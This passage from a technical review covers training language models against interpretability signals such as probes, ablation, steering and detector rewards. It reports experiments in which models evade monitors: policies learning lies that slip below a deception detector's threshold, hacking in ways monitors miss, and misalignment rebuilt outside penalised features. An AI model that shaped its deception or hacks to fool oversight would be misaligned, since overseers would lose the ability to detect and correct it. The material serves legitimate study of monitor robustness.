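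In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied a case in which the training data kept rewarding bad behaviour. They targeted emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to general prompts from 0 to 40 per cent.

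They used a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features and looked for those that controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening such a feature had to make the original model misbehave, and weakening it had to repair the misaligned one. For 20 selected features, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

max(0, f − f_base)²

where f is the feature's coefficient in the model being trained and f_base its coefficient in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed.

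At λ = 1,000, the penalty cut misalignment from 40 to 21 per cent. At λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers became incoherent. An intermediate setting reduced misalignment by 93 per cent on average across six subject areas and raised incoherence by only 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data, as the researchers intended.

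These results came from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It returned even when they froze all the layers above the penalised one, so its return did not require changes to those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment, which suggests that the new signal was already present there. A second search found other features that could control the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. This suggests that training had rebuilt the signal outside the 20 features, much as the task gradient rebuilt it in h₂.

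A penalty can also target the model's dependence on a concept rather than the concept's presence. If y is the model's output and v is a direction for the concept, the dependence is ∇y·v, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along v. Fel and colleagues tested this on an image model trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures that always showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Ordinary training reached 51.6 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalties on dependence at the last layer raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

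The form of the penalty affected what the probe could still detect. Penalising (∇y·v)² left the original probe's AUROC near 1.0, because the model could keep representing the background without using it. Penalising (∇y·v)²(h·v)² drove the AUROC towards chance. Here h·v is the reading along v, so the penalty also falls when the activations stop representing the background. A gradient-based loss term therefore doesn't have to damage a probe, but a term that rewards a low reading tends to.

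### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds no detector score to the loss. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), it removes labelled concept directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length one, this works as follows:

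1. Researchers find a direction v that represents the unwanted concept.
2. On each training example, the program computes h and subtracts its component along v, so that h′ = h − (h·v)v.
3. The later layers use h′ instead of h, and the program calculates the ordinary task loss.
4. The gradient passes back through the same subtraction, which removes its component along v, and updates the weights.

The model must therefore fit the data without using v. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a test of this idea, called "circuit ablation fine-tuning". Setting four autoencoder features to zero only during text generation left the unwanted behaviour at 88 per cent. Setting the identified features to zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0 per cent, with a modest loss in coding ability. The test suggests that an edit can work during training even if the same edit fails afterwards, but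 it covers only one behaviour and a few features.

Ablation can lead to the same kind of evasion, even though it doesn't reward a low score. Fel and colleagues treat a projection like the one in step 2 as the limit of a very strong penalty. If the projection removes h₁ in the two-number model, the later layers can only use h₂. If the concept helped with the task, the model now makes errors that correlate with the concept, and gradient descent reduces these errors by writing the concept into h₂.

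For a linear model they calculated how quickly this starts. Let r be the weights with which the last layer reads the activation, let Pr be what remains of r after the projection, and let β be the weight of the concept in the best linear prediction of the answer. Just after the ablation, a new encoding of the concept grows along Pr at a rate of about

β·‖Pr‖

The rate is zero if β is zero, so there is no pressure for a concept to return if it doesn't help with the task. A concept that helps a lot returns quickly, in a direction that the model already uses for other things. In a simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and what the last layer could read rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

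A related experiment on the bird images shows that the new encoding may not be linear. Throughout training, Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at a middle layer, which removes a concept by making the average activation the same with and without it. At that layer, the original linear probe for the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and within two layers the linear probes worked again. The model had stored the background in how the activations varied around their average, and later layers turned this back into a linear signal. LEACE isn't identical to concept ablation, and an image classifier isn't a language model, so the result only suggests that concept ablation in language models could fail in the same way.

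*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes editing the weight gradients instead of the activations. The model keeps its representation of the concept, and the edit targets only the false association between the concept and the answer.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite of ablation: it adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The direction is a persona vector, a difference of averages for a character trait such as "evil". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

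1. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in an evil persona, and a second model keeps only the answers that show the trait. They collect answers without the trait in the same way.
2. They run the model on both sets and average the activations at each layer over all response tokens.
3. They subtract the average without the trait from the average with it, which gives the vector v.
4. During fine-tuning, the program replaces h with h + εv at one layer and every token, where ε is the steering strength. The loss is the ordinary one.
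5. After training, the developer removes the vector.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the added vector means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. For example, suppose a set of evil answers requires an activation of 3 along v. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains when the developer removes the vector. If steering supplies 5, the weights must learn −2.

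Grant and colleagues, some of whom work at Goodfire, tested steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Training on strongly evil data gave a score of 91.7, and steering with ε = 2 reduced this to 33.3. On moderately evil data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place, so the model probably did not merely learn to behave badly whenever something altered its activations.

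Stronger steering lowered the trait score further, to 2.8 at ε = 9, but it also prevented the model from learning harmless things in the same data. To measure this, Grant and colleagues wrote the evil answers entirely in capital letters. The trained model used capitals 99.4 per cent of the time without steering, but only 50.8 per cent of the time at ε = 2. Steering also worked poorly for some traits. The score for hallucination, or making up facts, fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

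Their measurements fit the textbook's explanation only up to a point. If ε changes slightly, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σ ∇L·v

where the sum runs over all the steered activations. The loss is lowest when steering supplies exactly as much of the trait as the data call for. In these experiments that was at ε = 0.75, and beyond it the loss rose, but the protection kept improving. At ε = 2 the average loss was 3.97 nats per token, compared with 3.70 without steering. The vector was supplying too much of the trait, so gradient descent pushed the model's own activations the other way. After training, their projection onto the evil direction was 7.0 lower than in the original model. Without steering, it was 5.7 higher.

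Ordinary gradient descent can thus lower a reading even though no term in the loss rewards a lower reading, and this may make the vector less useful. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), another Goodfire study, used steering in preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. The steering vector had less effect on the model after training, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored its effect. Steering also worked better on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* suggests that the model may learn to bypass steering that opposes what the data teach.

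Two groups have compared steering with penalties, and penalties did better in both studies, though each group was testing its own penalty against a method from elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that, across their six subject areas, penalising features prevented more misalignment than steering for the same loss of task performance. Fel and colleagues compared steering with a dependence penalty along the same direction, in preference training that normally makes a model more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. The penalty kept sycophancy near its original level while preserving almost all the gains from training, and steering did moderately well. Under the penalty, the original sycophancy direction became a somewhat less accurate detector (its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931), but a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

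Steering also has a practical limit for the coding environment, which uses reinforcement learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that steering was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but that in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all.

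### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* names concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among the inspirations for intentional design, a broader programme that aims to control what a model learns from each training example. Its main principle is not to fight gradient descent. If the model needs a concept to fit the data, blocking one direction for that concept will eventually fail, because the model will learn another way to express it.

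The essay illustrates this with a text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To see both effects, researchers compute the gradient with respect to the activations and compare it with the direction of each autoencoder feature. They weight each match by how active the feature is and average over the text. This gives a labelled list of the features that the update would strengthen or weaken. Some concern maths, others concern pirate speech, and a few are incidental, such as a feature for sentences that begin with "So".

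A developer could then keep the changes related to maths and drop the rest. Goodfire suggests that a language model given written principles could eventually make this choice for every example. Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the pirate behaviour in other ways. It claims that other algorithms work, but the essay doesn't describe them.

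Grant and colleagues' experiments support the negative half of this claim. When they deleted the evil component from the gradient at every layer, the trained model's evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without any intervention. Forcing that component to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5. But beyond one pass through the data, the forced gradient drove the activations far along the evil axis and the model stopped producing coherent text. Reversing the data's effect on the trait can therefore work briefly, but it isn't a stable training method.

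Critics reply that choosing among the components of a gradient is safe only if developers know all of them and interpret them correctly. Otherwise the training pressure moves into components that nobody has interpreted. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation only approximately, so part of every activation has no label, and labels can also be wrong. Two results fit this objection. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, misalignment returned through features outside the selected set. Fel and colleagues found the background signal with a nonlinear probe after LEACE had hidden it from linear ones.

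Goodfire concedes part of this in its essay, acknowledging that current tools rely heavily on linear decompositions, which miss some of the structure in a model's representations, and that labels may become outdated as training changes the model. It answers that training has so far not bypassed some of its methods, including one that takes rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the model. It also proposes guiding training with tools that need little compute, such as autoencoders, and checking the result with slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. This is the idea of a held-out detector, but Goodfire notes that if all the tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, a single change in the model could defeat them all.

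The objection is strongest when the data keep rewarding the unwanted behaviour, as the financial advice did, and weaker when an intervention removes the reason to learn it. Steering partly does this by supplying the trait itself. Whether intentional design does so more generally depends on algorithms that the essay leaves out.

### Where these methods belong in the order

Training with gradients through a detector is clearly the strongest form of optimisation against an interpretability signal. The loss directly rewards a lower score, and the gradient from each reading can adjust every weight below the probe. The dependence penalties of Fel and colleagues also use gradients at every step, but some of them left the probe intact, so this ranking applies better to losses that reward a low reading than to all losses that use activations.

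Concept ablation ranks just below training with gradients through a detector. It doesn't reward the model for a low score, but it uses the full direction v on every token and forces the reading along v to zero at the edited layer. Because the edit forces that zero, it is not evidence about the model, and training can rebuild the concept elsewhere if the task needs it.

Preventative steering does not belong in this order because it adds the same vector whatever the activations contain, so no detector reading enters training and nothing favours a model for scoring well. But steering can push the model's activations below their original level along the vector, so a low reading afterwards is partly a result of the steering. A developer who steers with a persona vector needs a different detector to check the trained model, even if the original vector worked well for flagging training data beforehand.

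Intentional design is harder to place because the essay doesn't disclose its algorithms. If labelled gradient components determine what each update changes, interpretability readings influence training as often and as precisely as they do when they are part of the loss. It seems prudent to place it near the top of the scale until outside researchers have tested whether the behaviour and the detectors change together.

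## Adding the detector's score to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can train on a detector without backpropagating through it. The score s enters the reward as an ordinary number:

R = R_task − λ·s

Here s can be the detector's graded score, or simply 1 for a flagged rollout and 0 for any other. As in GRPO, the training program subtracts the group's average from each rollout's R to get its advantage A. It then changes the weights in proportion to

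A·∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to rollout y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. The detector affects only A. A high detector score makes a rollout less likely as a whole, but the update contains no information about which activations raised the score or how to lower them.

The difference matters most for representation evasion. In the invented two-number model, the later layers add the two numbers, so the activations on a dishonest response can change from h = (3, 0) to h = (0, 3) without affecting the output. Gradients through the probe push the weights towards that change. The reward update doesn't, because log π(y) depends only on the output probabilities, which stay the same. The change can still happen as a side effect, since updates that make one text more likely also alter the activations on other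 texts.

Developers can also choose whether the detector reads the policy's own activations or those of a frozen copy of the original model processing the same rollout. With a frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, so the policy can raise its reward through semantic evasion but not by changing its representations. The frozen copy requires holding a second model in memory and running an extra pass over every rollout. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda expected even the simpler version to be annoying enough that AI companies would adopt it only for a significant gain. A commenter replied that it would take "at most a few days to implement".

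### When honesty pays

Suppose a hack always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The detector flags a share r of the hacks (its recall) and a share f of the honest attempts (its false-positive rate), and each flag costs λ. The average rewards are

honest: p − λf

hack: 1 − λr

As long as r is larger than f, honesty pays better if

λ > (1 − p)/(r − f)

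The numerator is how much more reward a hack earns than honest work when there is no detector. The denominator is how much more often the detector flags a hack than an honest attempt. With p = 0.35, r = 0.7 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 0.65/0.65 = 1.0. If recall then falls to 0.3, it must exceed 0.65/0.25 = 2.6. A developer who set λ at 1.5 would be safe at first, because honest work would earn an average reward of 0.275 and hacking would earn −0.05. After recall fell, hacking would earn 0.55, while honest work would still earn 0.275.

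The same formula works for other reward scales if the numerator is the gap between the average rewards for a hack and an honest attempt. In the LeetCode environment, a hack earns 3.5 and an honest attempt that compiles earns about 1.1 at the start of training. For a probe with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the penalty per flag would therefore have to exceed 2.4/0.85, or about 2.8.

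Raising λ can make up for falling recall only up to a point, because false positives also penalise honest attempts. If the policy can give an empty answer that earns 0 and never sets off the detector, honest work beats the empty answer only while λ is below p/f, or 7 in this example. When recall r is below f/p, or about 0.14, any λ large enough to deter cheating exceeds that limit, so no penalty makes honest work the best option.

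Average recall can also be misleading. Suppose three quarters of the hacks are uncommented and a quarter carry a comment that explains them away, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the uncommented hacks and 10 per cent of the commented ones. Average recall is 0.7, so a penalty slightly above 1.0 looks sufficient. But the policy can choose between the two styles, and the break-even penalty is about 0.76 for uncommented hacks and 13 for commented ones. With a penalty of 1.0, the policy can still gain a lot of reward from commented hacks. Whether a penalty is sufficient therefore depends on the detector's recall on the least detectable hack that the policy can find.

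Training can also make honesty more attractive by making the policy better at the task. If p rises from 0.35 to 0.7, the original break-even penalty falls from 1.0 to about 0.46. Nanda's post argues more generally that when a desirable alternative exists, an intervention only has to be robust enough to outweigh how "dispreferred" that alternative is. In the formula, 1 − p measures how dispreferred honesty is.

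The formula compares average rewards, but training can only reinforce what the policy samples. If every rollout in a group is a hack, a penalty of any size can only favour unflagged hacks over flagged ones.

### Probes as the main reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to supply most of the reward rather than a penalty. They wanted to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Checking the factual claims in every rollout by web search would have been too expensive. They estimated that it would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. The approach relies on earlier findings that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states it confidently.

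The researchers had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers, in areas such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the claims that could be checked and looked them up on the web. With labels from Gemini, the researchers trained four probes:

- a localisation probe, which marks where each checkable claim begins and ends;
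- a classification probe, which estimates the probability that the claim is false;
- a retraction probe, which estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws a false claim;
- a correction probe, which estimates whether a correction properly replaces one.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy writes a short text in a separate context that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. The retraction or correction probe then scores this text. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so gibberish that scores well on the probe gets little reward. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers added a constraint that kept the two near a ratio of 40 to 60. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma throughout the 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

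On held-out questions, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims when it answered unaided. Another 13 came from the retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing its answer, which seems to have stopped it from building on its earlier mistakes and made it more cautious. The system also generated 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them.

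Much of this improvement did not require training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that inserting the untrained model's interventions already gave an in-context reduction of 24.9 per cent. The 10-point fall is therefore the better measure of how reinforcement learning changed the model's ordinary answers.

That fall does not appear to be an artefact of the probes, because Gemini measured it using web search. The trained model also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9 per cent of 1,000 blind pairwise comparisons. However, Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so the policy may have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes share. Prasad and colleagues audited examples by hand to guard against this.

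The researchers also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. With a fixed threshold, 85 per cent of the claims that the two monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56 per cent of all false claims. Before training, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94, but AUROC is a different measure, and the researchers calculated it with the boundaries of each claim already marked. We therefore can't tell from these results whether training made the probes less accurate, or by how much. The monitoring probes had also never supplied a reward, so training was less likely to affect them.

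In a more relevant check, the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, reading activations first from the frozen copy and then from the trained policy. The chosen interventions corrected or retracted essentially the same share of false claims in both cases. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run and only tests whether the probes rank candidates equally well. If all the scores had shifted by the same amount, the choice would not have changed.

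Goodfire's experiment shows that 360 steps of optimisation against text-based scores produced real improvements without much semantic evasion, and that the side effects on the policy's representations were small. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change this, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". Goodfire also concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations", but the experiment can't support that comparison, because the reward never depended on the policy's representations. A policy that moved a concept from one direction to another would have received the same reward.

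The policy also had little to gain from evading the probes in this task. No part of the reward favoured false claims, so the policy didn't have to give up a rewarded behaviour to score well on the probes.

### When lying pays unless the detector catches it

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of the research organisation FAR.AI built a setting that rewards lying. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log records that it recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts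 it.

The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones always recognise it. The detector decides which answers go to the expensive labellers. It is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers trained on 5 per cent of the data. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The detector reads each answer in the rest of the dataset.
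2. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1.
3. These rewards determine how likely a simulated labeller is to prefer one answer to the other. An undetected lie beats the truth about 73 per cent of the time.
4. The researchers train a policy on the resulting preferences.

The experiment compared two methods for the last step. In the first, a reward model learns from the preferences and then scores new answers that the policy generates during training with GRPO. This is on-policy training, because the policy learns from its own current output. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in each stored pair. This is off-policy, because the policy generates no answers of its own during training. In both cases the detector influences only the labels, and it runs on answers that existed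 before training, so the policy can't benefit from representation evasion.

With these rewards, a lie earns 2 − 3r on average, where r is the detector's recall, and the truth earns 1, so honesty has the higher average reward if recall is above one third. False positives don't change this threshold, because the expensive labellers correct them.

The GRPO policies needed much better detectors to stay honest than the break-even formula predicts. Once recall fell below about 70 to 75 per cent, more than 85 per cent of their answers were lies. At 70 per cent recall, the lies in the dataset earn only −0.1 on average, so a policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have stayed honest. These policies learned to write the lies that it missed. After training with a detector whose recall was 57 per cent, 93 per cent of one policy's answers were lies, and almost all of those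 lies scored below the detector's threshold. Recall measured before training is therefore the wrong number to use in the break-even formula.

Some of the evasive answers are easy to recognise as lies. One question was about a museum exhibit on a company's environmental record, which the background information described as fabricated. When asked whether anyone had independently verified the claims, a trained policy answered that they came from public reports and needed no independent verification. The detector gave this answer a 0.0006 probability of being a lie. It gave a probability above 0.9999 to the dataset's plain lie, which was that independent auditors had confirmed the claims.

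With a stronger reward model, the detector needed higher recall to make policies honest. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the assigned rewards themselves instead of the noisy preferences, policies became honest only above a recall of about 75 per cent. In the same comparison, the threshold with the ordinary reward model was about 60 per cent, somewhat lower than their main estimate. A reward model that needs fewer examples to learn can recognise and reward undetected lies even when they are rare. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have this problem too, though larger models also allow better detectors. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

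KL regularisation also made a large difference. In GRPO the policy maximises

R − β·D(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is a version of Llama that the researchers had fine-tuned on the preferred answers, and which seldom lied. With a recall of about 70 per cent and β below 0.05, roughly 90 per cent of the answers were undetected lies. Raising β brought the rate down towards zero. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so at the default β of 0.1 that gain covers about 10 nats of extra divergence, while at β = 0.001 it covers 1,000. With so much freedom the policy settled on a single template for its evasive answers. When recall was about 90 per cent, β mattered much less, probably because the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

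By contrast, DPO policies lied in fewer than 25 per cent of their answers at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. Changing β had no clear effect. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to DPO's lack of exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and scores all of them, which reveals which wordings of a lie earn more reward. DPO gets one truthful and one deceptive answer per question, which makes it hard to separate the wording that fools the detector from the other differences between the two answers. The DPO policies seem to have learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not how to tailor their lies to the detector. However, off-policy training such as DPO usually produces a weaker model.

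The detector was still somewhat useful against the evasive GRPO policies. Many of their lies scored just below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false positives. This fits how the labels worked, since a lie slightly below the threshold earned the same reward of 2 as one far below it, and lowering the score further earned nothing extra.

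In one variant, the researchers penalised every flagged answer without sending it to an expensive labeller, so truthful answers sometimes earned −1 too. Preliminary results were similar up to a recall of about 90 per cent, but above that lying became more common again. The break-even formula doesn't predict this, since with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, a lie earns −0.97 on average and the truth earns 0.8. The researchers suggest that the false positives gave the reward model extra examples of what sets off the detector. The increase in lying came largely from one policy, so it may not be reliable.

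Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90 per cent, off-policy training, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate detector to check for evasion. The recall at which policies switch to lying probably depends on the dataset. Their detector was also trained on data from the same source as the answers it judged, and a developer looking for rare deception may not have such data. They also doubt that strong regularisation is practical for the largest models, since training methods for reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

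### Whether a reward is milder than a gradient

Neither experiment backpropagated through the detector, so we can't tell from them whether doing so would have done more harm. Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game provides better evidence, because they used the same probe as a penalty with and without gradients through it. The probe's accuracy fell much further when they used those gradients.

That result fits Nanda's expectation. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he writes that a probe in the reward seems less concerning to him because no gradient passes through it, "though it could still break the probe". A commenter disagreed and guessed that the model would soon learn to think in ways that don't trigger the probe. The same commenter expected evasion learned by reinforcement to carry over to more probes than evasion learned by backpropagation.

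*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a post written in response to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, argues that moving a detector from the loss to the reward only slows evasion down. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise objectives that have no usable gradient, so removing the detector's gradient doesn't prevent evasion. The post points out that reinforcement learning regularly turns successes as rare as about one in 10,000 into reliable skills. If lies that the probe misses started and stayed at that rate, a run as long as Wong and colleagues' 102,400 rollouts would contain about ten of them, and Cundy and Gleave's 150,000 would contain about 15. Whether this is enough for the policy to learn to lie undetected depends on how quickly honest responses become more common in the meantime. The post adds that slowness is also a drawback, because a gradient might remove the lying almost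 at once, while a reward leaves the policy more time to explore ways of lying undetected.

Commenters on the post replied that a reward acts on the policy's outputs and affects its representations only indirectly. One gave the example of rotating the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. If every layer rotates what it writes and reverses the rotation when it reads, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but a fixed probe now reads the wrong direction. As with the point about log π(y), the reward therefore encourages responses that don't set off the probe, without encouraging the model to represent a given response differently.

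The author answered that the model's actions also affect its activations, because a language model reads the text it has already written. If an opening sentence puts the model into a state the probe misses, reinforcement learning will favour that sentence. That is true, but the change happens through the text. If a frozen copy of the original model gives the same text a low score, the evasion is semantic. It is therefore reasonable to expect both undetected lies, as the author does, and less direct pressure on representations, as the commenters do.

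The prediction that evasion will carry over to other probes is also more plausible for semantic evasion. Detectors trained on similar examples of blatant lying may all miss a lie that sounds cautious, because none was trained on one. Moving a concept from one direction to another defeats only the detectors that use the old direction, and Fel and colleagues could still find the concept with a new linear probe. Nanda and his critic may therefore both be right, Nanda about probes that fail because representations moved, and his critic about probes that all miss the same kind of text.

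Later in the thread, a commenter, apparently Nanda, calls an ordinary reward model "basically just a probe", because it computes its score as w·h + b from the last layer's activations. Cundy and Gleave built theirs this way, replacing Llama's output layer with a linear one. The commenter takes the long use of reward models as a sign that training on a probe is feasible and has not seriously harmed interpretability. But the policy normally can't change a reward model's activations, so the precedent is relevant to detectors that read a frozen copy, as in *Features as Rewards*, and is weak evidence about probes on the policy's own activations. Even for frozen copies it is only partly reassuring, since Gao and colleagues' policies learned to exploit their reward models through text alone.

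## Discarding flagged samples, compared with penalising them

A developer can discard a flagged response instead of penalising it. The effect depends on what the developer does with the remaining responses. When a finished model is in use, a program can reject flagged outputs and sample again. A developer can also fine-tune the model on responses the detector accepted, or drop flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning (screening).

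Discarding flagged samples at inference, when the model is in use, doesn't change the weights, so the model can't adapt to the detector. Users still receive whatever the detector misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) cites a finding by Stroebl and colleagues that the rate at which an imperfect checker accepts wrong answers limits how much resampling against it can help.

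Developers can also train the same filter into the model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a rule that accepts each response with a probability that depends on how likely the model was to write it. Rejection sampling with this rule needs no training, but it takes many samples if the rule accepts few responses. A developer can instead convert the rule into a bonus reward and fine-tune on it, which in theory gives the same distribution of outputs. This equivalence holds for any fixed acceptance rule, but a probe on the policy's own activations isn't fixed, because fine-tuning changes those activations.

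Fine-tuning on accepted samples is often called rejection fine-tuning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using maths and coding prompts with loopholes and a detector that uses gradients to identify hacks. Of the responses this detector accepted, 88 per cent passed counterfactual tests, which indicate whether a solution is genuine, compared with 71 per cent for a rival detector. Even the better filter therefore probably let some hacks into the training data.

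### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and the detector catches 70 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest responses. It flags 140 hacks and 40 honest responses. Discarding these leaves 820 responses, of which 60 (7.3 per cent) are hacks. The filter has cut the share of hacks by almost two thirds, but the detector missed all the hacks that remain.

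If the detector missed those 60 hacks at random, a model that imitates the accepted responses will produce the same mixture of hacks as before, and recall will stay at 70 per cent. But suppose, as in the earlier example, that three quarters of the hacks are uncommented, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of uncommented hacks but only 10 per cent of commented ones. The filter then passes 15 uncommented hacks and 45 commented ones. If the next model reproduces that mixture, recall falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 per cent.

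The table repeats this for three rounds with the same detector. In one version, the model only imitates what the filter accepted. In the other, the task reward also doubles the odds of a hack relative to an honest response in each round.

| Rounds of filtering | Recall | Share of hacks, imitation only | Share of hacks, task reward favours hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
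| 2 | 13% | 5.5% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.1% | 29.9% |

With imitation only, filtering reduces hacking but soon stops helping. When the task reward favours hacking, the filter helps for one round, and then commented hacks become dominant. If the detector's errors were random, recall would stay at 70 per cent and the share of hacks would fall to 5.9 per cent after three rounds, even if the task reward doubled the odds of hacking each round. The same average recall can lead to very different results, depending on whether the missed hacks share a feature the model can learn.

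Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this pattern with monitors deliberately designed to miss some hacks. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a little extra reward for using any of four filler words, but the monitor recognised only three of them. A penalty taught the model to use the fourth word consistently. Across the six environments, penalising flagged responses had much the same result as dropping them. The models still hacked often, but almost only in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail like this, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

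A developer who measures progress with the same detector may not notice the errors it misses. Rajput and colleagues had a language model check a smaller model's answers to maths problems, then trained the smaller model on corrections of the rejected answers. The error rate measured by the checker stayed near 3 per cent, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. The result shows that a filter can greatly understate the error rate, but not that filtering selected for hidden errors, because they ran the loop only once and the fine-tuning itself damaged the smaller model.

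Perfect detection doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report that a model can become more inclined to hack after fine-tuning on samples that contain no hacks. They used a form of context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce, without a certain prompt, the responses it gave with that prompt. In half of the training samples, the reasoning mentioned a test case, and in 32 per cent it stated an intention to pass the tests. A filter that judges only the outcome leaves such reasoning in the data.

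### A direct comparison in reinforcement learning

Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged samples with screening them out in the LeetCode environment and two others. In the medical chat environment, a patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference earns 1, and an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so the model can hack the reward through sycophancy. In the biography environment, detail counts twice as much as accuracy in the reward, and the model learns to invent facts.

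They trained Qwen3-4B with ten random seeds per setting and no chain of thought. The detectors were probes on the policy's own activations and language-model judges that rated each response from 0 to 10. In the coding environment, a run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

The standard intervention was a penalty of 3.0 for each flagged rollout, equal to the reward for a correct solution. The models still hacked in most coding runs, whether a probe or a judge did the flagging, and they solved fewer problems than models trained without the loophole. On stored responses from this environment, the probe caught only 51 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6 per cent of the other responses. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the other responses.

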